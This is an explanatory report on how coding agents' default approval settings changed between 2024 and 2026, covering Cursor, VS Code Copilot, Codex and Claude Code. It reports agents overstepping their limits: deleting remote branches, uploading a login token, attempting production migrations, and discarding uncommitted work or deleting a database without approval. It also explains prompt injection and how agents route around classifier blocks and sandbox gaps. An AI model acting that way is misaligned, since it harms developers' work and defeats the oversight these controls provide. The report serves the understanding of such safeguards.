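# How Coding Agents' Default Approval Settings Changed, 2024–2026

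## What an approval default is and how a release can change it

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model use a developer's computer. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as a bug to fix, and the agent reads and edits the project's files, runs commands in a terminal, checks the output, and continues until the work seems finished. Widely used examples include the code editor Cursor, GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and several agents from Google.

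Each of these coding agents comes with a rule for when it must show the user a proposed action and wait for the user to allow or refuse it. This pause is called an *approval prompt*. Users can usually change the rule, and the *approval default* is the rule that applies if they haven't changed any settings. Vendors can change the default in a software update, and they did so repeatedly between late 2024 and December 2026. A change is a *loosening* if the agent then asks users on the default about fewer kinds of action, and a *tightening* if it asks them about more.

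### Why agents ask

Coding agents need a lot of access to be useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code works with the user's own files, command line and network connection. The agent can therefore delete, overwrite or upload anything the developer can.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the dangers by cause. An overeager agent may take a step that helps with the task but that the user never authorised, such as using a credential it found. An agent may also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. The company's log of internal incidents includes several cases of overeagerness. Claude deleted remote branches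 (shared lines of development) after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, on a live production system.

An approval prompt lets a person stop an agent's action before it happens. Prompts also interrupt the person's work, and vendors have tried several arrangements that interrupt less.

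### Approval arrangements and a task of seven actions

Suppose an agent does seven things during a task. It reads a source file, edits that file, runs the project's tests on the local machine, downloads a package (a library of other people's code), discards uncommitted changes in git, pushes commits to a remote repository, and edits a file outside the *workspace*, the project folder it is working in. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, can restore any committed version of a file, but uncommitted changes exist only in the working copy, so discarding them usually destroys them. A push sends commits to a server, where colleagues and automated systems may retrieve them immediately.

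The simplest arrangement is to ask before each action. Claude Code launched with a default close to this, in which the agent could read freely but needed approval for writing, shell commands and network access. This report calls such a mode a *manual mode*, though vendors have labelled it Suggest, Default or Manual. The task produces six prompts in this mode because only reading needs no approval.

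*Review after editing* removes one of the six prompts. The agent writes its changes to workspace files immediately, and the user reviews the differences later and keeps or undoes them. Skipping the prompt is reasonable for files under version control, where a bad edit is easy to see and reverse, but it would be less reasonable for a push.

An *allowlist* is a list of commands or tools that run without a prompt. If the test command is on the list and workspace edits still need no approval, five prompts become four. VS Code has an allowlist for terminal commands. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run automatically, risky ones such as `rm` (delete) need approval, and a command with several parts runs without a prompt only if every part matches a rule that allows it. But the rules match the text of the command, so an allowed test command runs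 whatever the test files contain, including lines the agent wrote a minute earlier. Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

With a *sandbox*, the operating system instead limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network, and the agent acts without asking inside those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs both limits because without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network. If the sandbox lets commands write anywhere in the workspace but blocks the network, the agent can make the edit, run the tests and discard the changes without asking, but it needs permission for the download, the push and the edit outside the workspace, which makes three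 prompts. The uncommitted work is lost without a prompt because it was inside the workspace, so this kind of sandbox protects the rest of the machine better than the project.

In Codex, by contrast, the git folder, where git keeps a project's history, is read-only even when the agent may write to everything around it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The code change that introduced this on macOS, *make .git read-only within a writable root when using Seatbelt*, came with a warning that commands such as `git commit` would fail and that Codex would have to ask for approval. Discarding changes with a command like `git reset --hard` also writes to that folder, so the count rises to four.

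A *reviewer model* is a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Vendors call it a classifier, Auto-review or assisted permissions. Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Reads and edits inside the workspace skip the classifier, and the other five actions go to it unless one of the user's own rules already settles them. Codex sends its reviewer only actions that would otherwise need approval, so the tests run in the sandbox without review and the other four actions go to the reviewer.

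The user then usually sees no prompt, but some of the seven actions may still be blocked. In the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier lets the agent install packages that the project already declares and push to the project's own repository. By default it blocks `git reset --hard` and similar commands, which it presumes would discard uncommitted work. The agent receives the refusal and tries another approach, and Claude Code resumes prompting only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In other products, a single block can lead to a prompt. VS Code asks the user about any call that its reviewer does not approve. Cursor's *Run Modes* says that if the agent persists with an action the classifier blocked, the user decides whether to allow it.

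*Full bypass*, the most permissive mode, runs every action with no prompt and no reviewer. Developers often call it YOLO, and OpenAI's Codex accepts `--yolo` as an alias for the option that turns off both the sandbox and approvals. Anthropic recommends its version only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. By default, that version still prompts before a few catastrophic commands, such as one that deletes the user's home directory.

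| Arrangement | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | Workspace edit, tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 6 |
| Review after editing | Tests, download, discard, push, outside edit | 5 |
| Review after editing, with the test command on an allowlist | Download, discard, push, outside edit | 4 |
| Sandbox without network | Download, push, outside edit | 3 |
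| Sandbox without network, git folder read-only | Download, discard, push, outside edit | 4 |
| Reviewer model | Usually none | 0 |
| Full bypass | None | 0 |

Real products depart from these idealised counts. By default, Cursor's sandbox allows connections to a long list of addresses, including the main package registries and github.com, so the download runs without a prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the Copilot sandbox allows outbound network access by default. In such a sandbox, the three prompts can fall to two or even one.

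### Four questions for a changelog entry

A changelog line about "fewer interruptions" could describe a move between almost any two rows of that table, or no move for most users. Readers need to check whether the release changed the starting mode or only the modes users can choose from; whether the change covers edits, commands or both; which plans, operating systems and existing users it applies to; and whether the release also added another control.

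The *starting mode* is the permission mode in which a new session opens, while an available mode is one that a user can pick. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026, but developers had to enable it with a command and then switch to it. The approval default changed only in August, when auto mode became the starting mode on several plans.

Vendors' wording can make it unclear whether a release changes the default or only makes an option available. Version 1.124 of Visual Studio Code most likely made Autopilot, a setting under which the agent approves its own actions, available to all users without changing the starting mode, so a user who updated and changed no settings would still have seen prompts. Microsoft announced in the June 10 release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026), that "Autopilot is now enabled by default", and the news site Techzine reported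 that the release enabled it by default for all users. But the same release notes point to a separate setting for the permission level in which new chats begin. A month earlier, Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* had described the ordinary level, with its confirmation dialogs, as the default mode, and in November 2026 Microsoft still gave manual permissions as the default.

Dropping approval for commands removes more protection than dropping it for edits. Of the six actions that prompt in manual mode, two are edits and four are commands. Allowing workspace edits without approval leaves five prompts, while allowing all commands would leave two. Those two would offer little protection, since a command can rewrite a file as easily as an editing tool can. A setting for edits can also cover some commands. Anthropic says Claude Code's mode for accepting edits also runs `rm`, `mv` and `sed`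 (commands that delete, move and rewrite files) without a prompt inside the workspace.

A new default rarely reaches everyone at once. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code from August 14 for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, stayed on the old default for the time being. Users who had chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. The new default required version 2.1.228 on macOS and Linux, and 2.1.233 on native Windows. In Codex, the default can vary by folder, because OpenAI recommends letting the agent act freely within the workspace for folders under version control and giving it read-only access for the rest. When Cursor deprecated its Ask Every Time mode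 in May 2026, it closed the mode to new users.

If a release also adds another control, the number of prompts becomes a poor guide to how much the agent can do. In Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent can touch and the approval policy determines when it must ask, as course slides from UT Austin explain. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but the sandbox also confined writing to the workspace and denied network access by default. A Codex user who combines a read-only sandbox with the approval policy "never" sees no prompts, and the agent can perform only the reading among the seven actions. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode also produces no prompts, because it blocks every action that would otherwise prompt the user.

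Two settings can also produce the same number of prompts but limit the agent differently. In the example, the allowlist and the sandbox with a read-only git folder both produce four prompts. The tests run with the developer's full access to the disk and the network under the allowlist, but without full access to either in the sandbox. VS Code users can choose Allow all, which removes the prompts, and keep the sandbox on. Microsoft notes that terminal commands are then still restricted, although the sandbox does not cover all other tools.

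### The limits of changelogs as evidence

Release notes give the date of a version, but a user's default may change on a different date. Microsoft described VS Code 1.124 as "rolling out gradually to all users" and gave no schedule. In Claude Code, the version number alone does not determine the starting mode, which depends partly on feature flags, settings that the program fetches from Anthropic's servers. The first session after an installation may therefore open in manual mode and the next one in auto mode. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely.

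Documentation is an even weaker record because vendors overwrite it. In September 2026, Anthropic's page on permission modes listed auto mode as the starting mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* extends this to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally, starting with version 2.1.283. Vendors also edit dated announcements. Anthropic's August 7 post now opens with an October 22 update, and its title includes the Ultra plan, which the sentence announcing the August 14 change does not mention. Where no older copy exists, it may only be possible to place a change between two dates.

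Vendors also rename and reclassify approval settings. In its changelog for March and early April 2026, GitHub (2026) listed the permission levels in VS Code as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. By November, Microsoft had changed the levels to Manual, Assisted and Allow all, and had reclassified Autopilot as an "agent mode" in Copilot's main type of session. A reader who compared the two lists could mistake the reclassification for a removal. In Claude Code's settings file, the value for manual mode is still `default`, although newer versions also accept `manual`. A user whose sessions start in auto mode by default can therefore switch to manual mode by setting the value to `default`.

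A changelog also doesn't show how many people work under the rule it describes. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in full bypass, where the agent was already doing nearly everything without asking.

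## Cursor: from an optional YOLO mode to Auto-review

Cursor twice changed the default mode that determines when its agent asks for approval to run commands, and it loosened the sandbox between those changes. The default for ordinary edits barely changed. Until autumn 2025, users had to approve every terminal command unless they changed their settings. From version 2.0, released in late October 2025, commands on Macs ran in a sandbox without a prompt by default. From version 3.6, released on May 29, 2026, new users started in Auto-review, where a reviewer model evaluates calls that can't run in the sandbox.

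These changes all happened while the editor was still called Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that Grok Build kept Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

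### Edits: saved first, reviewed afterwards

Before Cursor had an agent, it had Composer, which could change several files at once. A patch to version 0.42 let Composer "auto apply" changes to files outside the context the user had given it. Version 0.43 added an early agent that could choose its own context and use the terminal. It also put Composer in the sidebar with inline diffs, which mark old and new lines in the file. Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh* lists both versions but doesn't make clear whether 0.43 wrote changes to disk before the user accepted them.

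From version 0.44 at the latest, Cursor's default was for users to review edits after the agent had made them. In the release notes of December 17, Cursor (2024) wrote that the agent "auto-saves changes to disk". The same release improved the interface for reviewing changes.

Some users did have to approve edits in spring 2025. In the forum thread *No auto-apply after the last update*, a user on version 0.48.7 complained that they had to open each file and press "apply", despite a setting that let the agent modify files freely. The user thought this was a bug, but another participant said the 0.48 upgrade had turned the setting off once, as a precaution, because auto-run was changing. Cursor's example of a custom mode in that release had automatic edits on and automatic commands off, so the company probably hadn't meant to start asking about every edit.

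Cursor had separate approval prompts for edits to a few kinds of file. It could ask before the agent edited dotfiles (configuration files whose names begin with a dot) until February 2026, when version 2.5 removed that protection to get rid of "unexpected approval prompts". The previous release had already stopped requiring approval for edits to the agent's own rules and skills files in sandboxes.

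Other releases made the later review easier to skip. Fenner (*Cursor › Composer*) found that a July 2025 build had a setting switched on that accepted pending diffs whenever the user committed. Version 2.5 removed the setting, so committing always accepted them. It also stopped showing diffs inside the file by default and left them in a separate review panel. Accepting a diff doesn't change the code, because the edits are already on disk, but a user who commits without opening the panel may never look at what the agent wrote.

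### YOLO mode, auto-run and the end of the denylist

By contrast, Cursor's default settings before version 1.3 required approval for "every terminal call", according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*). Yolo Mode, which arrived with version 0.44 in December 2024, let users opt out of the approval prompts.

Cursor's YOLO mode was milder than the full bypass its name suggests. In *Auto Accept/Run in Composer Agent Mode?*, a staff member said that users could set which commands should and shouldn't run automatically, and that the mode blocked destructive commands such as `rm` by default.

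In early 2025, version 0.46 made agent mode the default for new conversations, though the agent still asked users before running commands. The same release let Yolo mode run tools that other programs offer through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A patch soon added an option to exclude these tools.

By version 0.48, in spring 2025, Cursor was calling the feature auto-run in its changelog. That release also switched auto-run off for everyone who had enabled it. Cursor's *Chat tabs, Custom modes & Faster indexing* attributes the change to reliability problems with a feature called the "auto-run prompt", which Cursor removed. Those users had to approve commands until they turned auto-run on again. The default stayed the same, since a user who had changed nothing was already approving every command. In June, a user of version 1.0 was still looking for the YOLO settings, and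 deanrie (2025), in *Where is the YOLO mode configuration in 1.0?*, explained for Cursor that the mode was now called auto-run.

Auto-run could use an allowlist or a denylist, which names the commands that must not run automatically. Cursor dropped the denylist in version 1.3 because, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, an agent could easily get around it by writing a forbidden command in another form. AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* dates the switch to July 2025. That month, a staff member told positron in *Executes commands without permission* that the denylist was "being deprecated". An allowlist is safer because an unlisted command leads to a prompt instead of running automatically, as it would under a denylist. The change affected only people who had turned auto-run on.

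### The sandbox of versions 1.7 and 2.0

Allowlists were also weak because users made them too broad. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* gives `zsh`, `npx run` and even `find` as examples of entries that grant an agent more than the user intends. `zsh` is a shell, so a user who allows it has allowed nearly any command, and `find` can delete the files it finds. Cursor chose to sandbox commands rather than build a much finer allowlist.

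The sandbox first appeared in version 1.7, in autumn 2025, for people who used allowlist mode. Commands on their list ran as before. Other commands, which would previously have triggered a prompt, now ran in the sandbox without one. If a command failed and Cursor detected that the sandbox was the cause, it asked the user whether to retry outside it, according to Cursor's *Agent Autocomplete, Hooks, and Team Rules*.

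Version 2.0 extended this to users who had not chosen a setting. Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* announced that agent commands would now run in the sandbox "by default on macOS". A sandboxed command could read the whole file system, except files hidden by the user's `.cursorignore` file. It could write only to the workspace and to `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, and it had no network access. The model could run a command outside these limits only with the user's approval. One setting allowed git writes without approval, and another allowed network access automatically.

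At first the change covered only Macs on the Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra plans, and Team and Enterprise customers had to wait. Cursor still used the old allowlist with models that didn't support sandboxing. By May 2026 the sandbox also worked on Linux, and on Windows through WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

Version 2.0 greatly loosened approvals for the users it reached, who went from approving every command to approving only those that needed something outside the sandbox. Cursor maintained that the sandbox kept "the existing level of security". That is fair for files outside the workspace, which a sandboxed command couldn't change, but less so for the workspace itself, where a destructive command that a user could previously have stopped now ran without a prompt.

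In a thread about Cursor 2.0, one Mac user complained that Cursor used to ask about every command but had silently made the sandbox the default. The user feared that the agent might run a database client with production credentials, since the sandbox seemed to restrict only file writes. Cursor said the sandbox also blocked network access, so the agent should not have been able to reach a remote database unless the user had enabled network access.

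The allowlist was still on the settings page, but it no longer controlled whether a command ran. If `git status` was on the list and `git commit` wasn't, both ran, and the list determined at most which of them ran inside the sandbox. Many disputes on Cursor's forum began with users who thought the list still controlled which commands could run.

### Disputes over the allowlist and git

In October 2025 a user on version 1.7.46 reported that the agent had run `git commit`, which wasn't on the user's allowlist (*Dangerous change in last update!*). Cursor replied that the sandbox was an isolated environment that "doesn't affect your real file system". The user answered that the commit was real. Cursor's description of the sandbox supports this, since sandboxed commands write to the actual workspace, where a project's git history is normally stored. The user conceded that a commit destroys nothing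 but argued that it can add unreviewed code to a project under the developer's name.

*Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?* reports only three choices after version 2.0: Ask Every Time, Auto-Run in Sandbox, and Run Everything (Unsandboxed). The user who started the thread wanted the agent to run `pytest`, a testing tool, without asking each time, but didn't want it to run everything unprompted, and threatened to cancel their subscription. Staff pointed to a setting, Legacy Terminal Tool, that restored the old allowlist, but they had no timeline for adding one to the new terminal. The sandbox would have run many `pytest` commands unprompted, but it would also have run many other commands, and another user objected that the agent could still commit code nobody had reviewed.

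In November 2025 a user reported in the thread *2.0.73*, named after the version, that the agent had tried to undo one change by running `git checkout` on a file, which erased all the user's uncommitted changes to that file. Staff replied that this "confirms the bug", referring to a known problem in which the sandbox bypassed the allowlist for git commands. They again recommended the Legacy Terminal Tool.

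Within a few months, much of what staff had called a bug became the documented behaviour. Cursor's *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, a changelog page that covers several releases, lists "Git writes are now allowed in sandboxes" for the release before 2.5. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, kept the git folder read-only.

Version 2.5, in February 2026, also let sandboxed commands reach a list of approved network addresses by default. As a result, `git clone`, `npm install` and `pip install`, which download code, now worked in the sandbox "out of the box". Users could instead restrict access to addresses they chose or remove the network limit altogether (Cursor's 2.5 changelog). The release also emptied the global ignore list by default because it caused problems with sandboxing, though patterns that users had already set continued to work.

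A user who updated to 2.5 then reported that the agent was running `git reset` and `git checkout` without confirmation, although neither command was on the allowlist (*Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*). The user also could no longer find a separate setting from earlier versions that made the agent ask before `commit`, `reset`, `restore` and `checkout`. Staff called this "a known issue", explained that Cursor doesn't apply the allowlist in sandbox mode, and acknowledged that the interface misleadingly showed the list as active. They again offered the Legacy Terminal Tool. The user replied that this didn't address the separate git setting, probably the one introduced with version 2.0, and asked why Cursor had removed it, but received no answer in the thread.

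In spring 2026 another user opened the root of the disk as a workspace and discovered that the agent could run commands across the whole machine (*Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*). A staff member confirmed that Auto-Run in Sandbox was the default and that commands inside the sandbox "do not prompt". The staff member explained that the workspace sets the sandbox's boundary, so opening the whole disk left nothing protected, and asked whether the user would still worry if the workspace were a single folder of source code. The user replied that some companies keep all their code in one repository, and asked whether Cursor was comfortable with an agent deleting files and destroying code by default. This was the stronger point, since the git complaints were about damage inside an ordinary project folder.

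### Auto-review's three checks

Cursor 3.5, released on May 22, 2026, stopped offering the Ask Every Time mode to new users, who could get the same behaviour by leaving the allowlist empty. It also merged the sandbox mode into a mode called Allowlist, in which sandboxing is optional. Users who want the allowlist to determine what runs without a prompt therefore have to leave sandboxing off.

Auto-review followed a week later in version 3.6. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex feature, also called Auto-review, that OpenAI had released about five weeks earlier. Cursor's version applies to shell commands, MCP tools and Fetch, the tool that retrieves web pages. *Auto-review Run Mode*, a staff announcement on Cursor's forum, describes three checks that run in a fixed order.

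Cursor first checks the allowlist. If the user has listed the command or MCP tool, the call runs immediately without further checks, so an overly broad entry is still as risky as it was in 2025.

If the call isn't on the list but is a shell command that can work within the sandbox's file and network limits, Cursor runs it there without a prompt. MCP and Fetch calls skip this step because the sandbox covers only shell commands. On systems with no sandbox, such as Windows without WSL2, everything that isn't on the list goes straight to the classifier. However, if a Linux system's kernel is too old, Cursor asks the user for approval instead, according to a copy of the documentation from late June that Tech Dev Notes preserved.

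The remaining calls go to the classifier, a small model that runs on Cursor's servers. The current documentation lists Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Claude Haiku as the fallback. The classifier receives the user's request and any custom instructions, and it can read and search files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives the example of `python script.py`, whose safety depends on the script's contents. If the classifier blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent may find another way to proceed. The user sees a prompt only if the agent still tries to go ahead with the blocked call, which is one reason only about 7% of chats in this mode involve any interruption, by Cursor's count.

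Most of the loosening in version 3.6 comes from this last check. Version 2.0 required the user's approval to run a command that needed to leave the sandbox or to retry one that the sandbox had stopped. In Auto-review, the classifier decides in both cases. According to a sentence still in Cursor's documentation, Cursor asks for approval when a command needs to bypass the sandbox. That sentence fits Allowlist mode better than the sequence described for Auto-review, and may be left over from an older version of the page.

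The order also matters for the git complaints. `git reset --hard` changes only files in the workspace and the project's git folder, and Cursor had allowed git writes in sandboxes since early 2026. By the documented order, the command would therefore run in the sandbox without reaching the classifier. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier blocks that command by default. Cursor's File-Deletion Protection can require approval for `rm` and other deletions, but discarding changes to a file doesn't delete the file. Users can also write instructions in plain English, such as to block certain commands, but these guide the classifier, so it isn't clear that they would affect a command already sent to the sandbox.

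Cursor warned in its announcement that the classifier can err in both directions and that Auto-review is a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It advised people who need strict control to stay on Allowlist and approve calls themselves. One of the first users to reply asked for Auto-review without the sandbox, which they had found only confused the model.

### New users got the default, existing users got a ticked box

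In an article from launch week, Gomes and McPeak wrote that Auto-review "is now the default for new users" and that existing users could enable it in the settings. Neither the forum announcement nor the release note for version 3.6 (Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*) called it the default. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded a new page on June 23 that labelled Auto-review as the default, and matching edits to several other pages. Cursor's table of changes now gives May 29 as the date Auto-review "shipped as the recommended default".

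So the update itself didn't move existing users to the new mode, but Cursor pushed them towards it. In June, Boudreaux reported in *Run mode not respected* that the approval card for a command now included an "Enable Auto-review" checkbox, already ticked. Clicking Run approved the command and also switched the user to Auto-review for all later sessions, even if they had deliberately chosen Allowlist. Staff called the box "an intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough on consent. They also said that anything unknown or risky still goes through the allowlist, the sandbox and a classifier, but this overstates the review, because a command that can run in the sandbox doesn't reach the classifier.

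The nudge continued in July. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a user reported having switched back to Allowlist at least ten times since June 30, when the editor began to run commands without approval and one of them deleted a database. Staff explained that the ticked box was changing the mode each time the user approved a command. That explains the switching, but not how the deletion got past Auto-review's checks, if that mode was on.

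A second staff member defended the design, arguing that Auto-review is safer for most people on Allowlist because they click Run on every command without thinking about it. If so, those people are also unlikely to notice a ticked box, and the nudge moves them to a mode that may well suit them. The nudge doesn't help a user who reads each command but misses the box once. Users can stop the nudge by unticking the box or choosing "Stop suggesting Auto-review", though another user in the thread couldn't find either option. Staff wrote that they were looking into how the prompt behaved.

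In spring 2026, Cursor's command-line version had already begun to suggest leaving auto-run on if a user had enabled it three times in a row, to avoid what Cursor called "endless approval loops". This was only a suggestion, whereas the ticked box took effect unless the user noticed and unticked it.

Auto-review is greyed out for users who connect their own API key to pay a model provider directly, because the classifier needs a model that Cursor manages (*The new feature auto-review mode is in grey*). These users remain on Allowlist. The same can happen to team members whose administrator has blocked Claude Haiku. Administrators can also restrict which modes members may choose.

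### Reading outside the workspace

Cursor's agent can read files anywhere on the machine that the user's account can, with exceptions such as ignored files, and by default it doesn't ask. The sandbox in version 2.0 already worked this way. Version 3.23, released on October 1, 2026, added a Read Access setting with two options. System, the default, keeps the old behaviour. Workspace makes the agent ask before it reads a file outside the workspace, unless the user has listed the location. Enterprise administrators can impose Workspace on everyone in their team.

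This default matters more since version 2.5 allowed network access. A hijacked agent might now be able to read a private key in another folder and upload it to an approved site such as github.com without an approval prompt. The Workspace setting reduces this risk by limiting what sandboxed commands can read on macOS and Linux.

### The seven actions under each default

The table shows how Cursor's successive defaults would handle the seven actions in the example task, assuming that the package comes from a major registry and that the agent uses its editing tool for the outside file. Auto-review doesn't cover that tool, but a separate External-File Protection can require approval for the edit. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how Cursor treated some actions. The treatment of a push, in particular, depends on whether the sandbox can reach the server and use the developer's login.

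| Default from | Applies to | Actions that cause a prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 (0.44) | All users | Tests, download, discard, push; possibly the outside edit | 4–5 |
| Late October 2025 (2.0) | Mac users on Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra | Download, push, outside edit; the discard sometimes ran without the approval it should have needed | 3–4 |
| February 2026 (2.5) | Users whose default was the sandbox | Outside edit; possibly the push | 1–2 |
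| May 29, 2026 (3.6), still in force in December | New users, and existing users who switched | Outside edit if the protection is on; otherwise only an action the agent insists on after a block | Usually 0–1 |

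## GitHub Copilot in VS Code: more automatic modes and a manual starting point

Microsoft gave VS Code users almost as many ways to avoid approval prompts as Cursor did, but it never made any of them the default for an ordinary session. In late 2026, a user who has changed no settings still has to approve a test run, a package download or a push. The example task produces five prompts under the default settings, up from four when agent mode first appeared. The main exception is a session in a separate copy of the repository, where Copilot works without approval prompts.

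### Edits at once, commands with permission

Agent mode arrived as a preview in February 2025. From the start, Copilot's default was to write its edits to the workspace immediately and let the user review them afterward by choosing Keep or Undo. It ran terminal commands only with the user's permission. A list above the chat box showed the files that AI had modified (Microsoft, *February 2025 (version 1.98)*, 2025).

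Version 1.99 added the first way to skip the prompts, an experimental global auto-approve setting that approved every tool call in every workspace. On July 9, 2025, version 1.102 added a narrower option, an allowlist and a denylist for terminal commands.

Microsoft's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025) describes the rules for the allowlist and denylist. An entry could be a regular expression (a text pattern) or the beginning of a command. The entry `npm run test`, for example, covered every command that started with those words. As in the current version, every part of a chained command had to match, and VS Code tried to detect commands nested inside other commands. The denylist overrode the allowlist, so a user could allow `npm run` but still require approval for `npm run danger`.

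This denylist was safer than the one Cursor abandoned that same month, because VS Code still prompted the user before running a command that was on neither list. A command that evaded the denylist ran without a prompt only if a broad allowlist entry covered it.

The allowlist was empty by default, so the release changed nothing for users who didn't edit it. Microsoft was considering adding harmless commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `echo`, and wanted to put `rm`, `curl` and `chmod` on the denylist. It thought short lists would be enough because VS Code already asks users whether they trust a folder, which Microsoft saw as protection against prompt injection. This trust check protects against instructions planted in an unfamiliar project, but not against those on a web page that the agent fetches while working in a trusted one.

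Microsoft also planned to merge the two lists in version 1.103, and by version 1.104 a single setting, `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove`, held both kinds of rule. In the same notes, Microsoft mentioned a third plan, for an opt-in feature that would let a language model judge whether a command was safe. It made a version of this feature generally available fifteen months later as assisted permissions.

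### Version 1.104 asks more often

The clearest tightening came on September 11, 2025, when version 1.104 began requiring the agent to ask before it edited dotfiles, files in common system folders, or anything outside the workspace. Before then, the agent could edit configuration files as freely as source code. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains that an accidental or malicious change to such a file could immediately harm the user's machine. The new requirement applied to everyone by default and accounts for the fifth prompt in the example task. Five months later, Cursor removed its own protection for dotfiles.

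Other changes affected users who had started to automate approvals. Terminal auto-approval now had an on/off switch, which organisations could also set for their staff (GitHub, 2025). Even with the switch on, no rule took effect until the user opted in through a menu in the chat. When a rule approved a command, the chat showed which rule it was. VS Code also began to warn users when the agent wanted to fetch web content with `curl`, `wget` or similar commands, because attackers often use such content for prompt injection. This warning partly closed the gap that trusting a folder had left.

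Microsoft restricted global auto-approve the most, having seen people turn it on without thinking through the consequences, some because they wrongly believed that terminal auto-approval required it. It renamed the setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and chose not to carry over the old value, so everyone who had used it got approval prompts again until they turned it back on. The first time they tried to use it, they now saw what Microsoft called a "deservedly scary-looking warning". Cursor had similarly switched off auto-run for its users that spring, but cited reliability problems.

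The release also made it easier to skip reviewing the agent's edits, because staging or committing a file in VS Code's Source Control view now automatically accepted the edits to that file.

The change to the default rules for commands is harder to date. Microsoft had "improved the defaults" by version 1.104, but those rules still applied only if users opted in. Its current documentation describes no opt-in, and common read-only commands run automatically by default, so the default for commands such as `ls` loosened at some point after September 2025. None of the four commands in the example task is read-only, so the count stays the same.

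### From session approvals to a permissions picker

Over the next six months, Microsoft added broader, optional approvals. In late 2025, it let users approve commands for the rest of a session. Microsoft's *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) lists security and trust as one of three themes, described there as a way to "confidently delegate more tasks to AI". Version 1.110, in early 2026, added the `/yolo` command, which users type in the chat box to turn off approvals. According to the current documentation, the command applies only to the session in which the user types it, and `/disableYolo` reverses it.

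From March 9, 2026, version 1.111 offered a choice of Default Approvals, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, which was still a preview, in a picker below the chat box. Visual Studio Magazine (2026) quoted Microsoft's descriptions of them. Default Approvals followed the user's existing settings and showed the usual dialogs. Bypass Approvals approved every tool call and retried after errors, but the agent could still stop to ask the user a question. Autopilot also answered such questions itself and kept going until it judged the task complete. Both automatic levels therefore skipped all approval prompts. A week later, version 1.112 brought permission levels to sessions that use Copilot's command-line agent, according to CoCalc's mirror of the extension changelog.

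A user can also loosen the rules one prompt at a time. When Copilot asks about a command, the default button is Allow Once, but a menu offers approval for the session or permanently. That approval can cover the exact command or a prefix such as `npm run build` with any arguments, and for files it can cover a whole git repository. Microsoft says that Always Allow writes a terminal approval into the user's settings, so someone who never opens the settings page can still build up an allowlist. Session approvals can still apply after the user closes the window and resumes the session.

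### What version 1.124 changed

Techzine repeated Microsoft's June 2026 announcement that Autopilot was "enabled by default" in version 1.124, and Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* used much the same words. If new chats had opened in Autopilot, updating alone would have taken a user from five prompts to none in the example task.

Autopilot almost certainly didn't become the default for new chats. Microsoft announced no new value for `chat.permissions.default`, the setting that controls this. Another setting in the announcement, `chat.tools.global.autoApprove`, lets organisations control the "visibility and usage" of Autopilot, which makes most sense if Autopilot is a menu option. Techzine mentioned that individual users set their own default with `chat.permissions.default`, but didn't distinguish between offering Autopilot and making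 it the default.

The notes don't give the default value of that setting, so they can't settle the question alone, but Microsoft's wording in later releases helps. In version 1.138, Microsoft announced that automations, which are agent tasks that run on a schedule, were "now enabled by default", although no automation exists until somebody creates it. It used the same phrase in version 1.144 for comparisons between models, which users start themselves. Both examples come from Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), an aggregator's copy of Microsoft's notes. In each case, the phrase means that users can use the feature without first turning on a setting. The same reading fits Autopilot, which still carried a Preview label in June.

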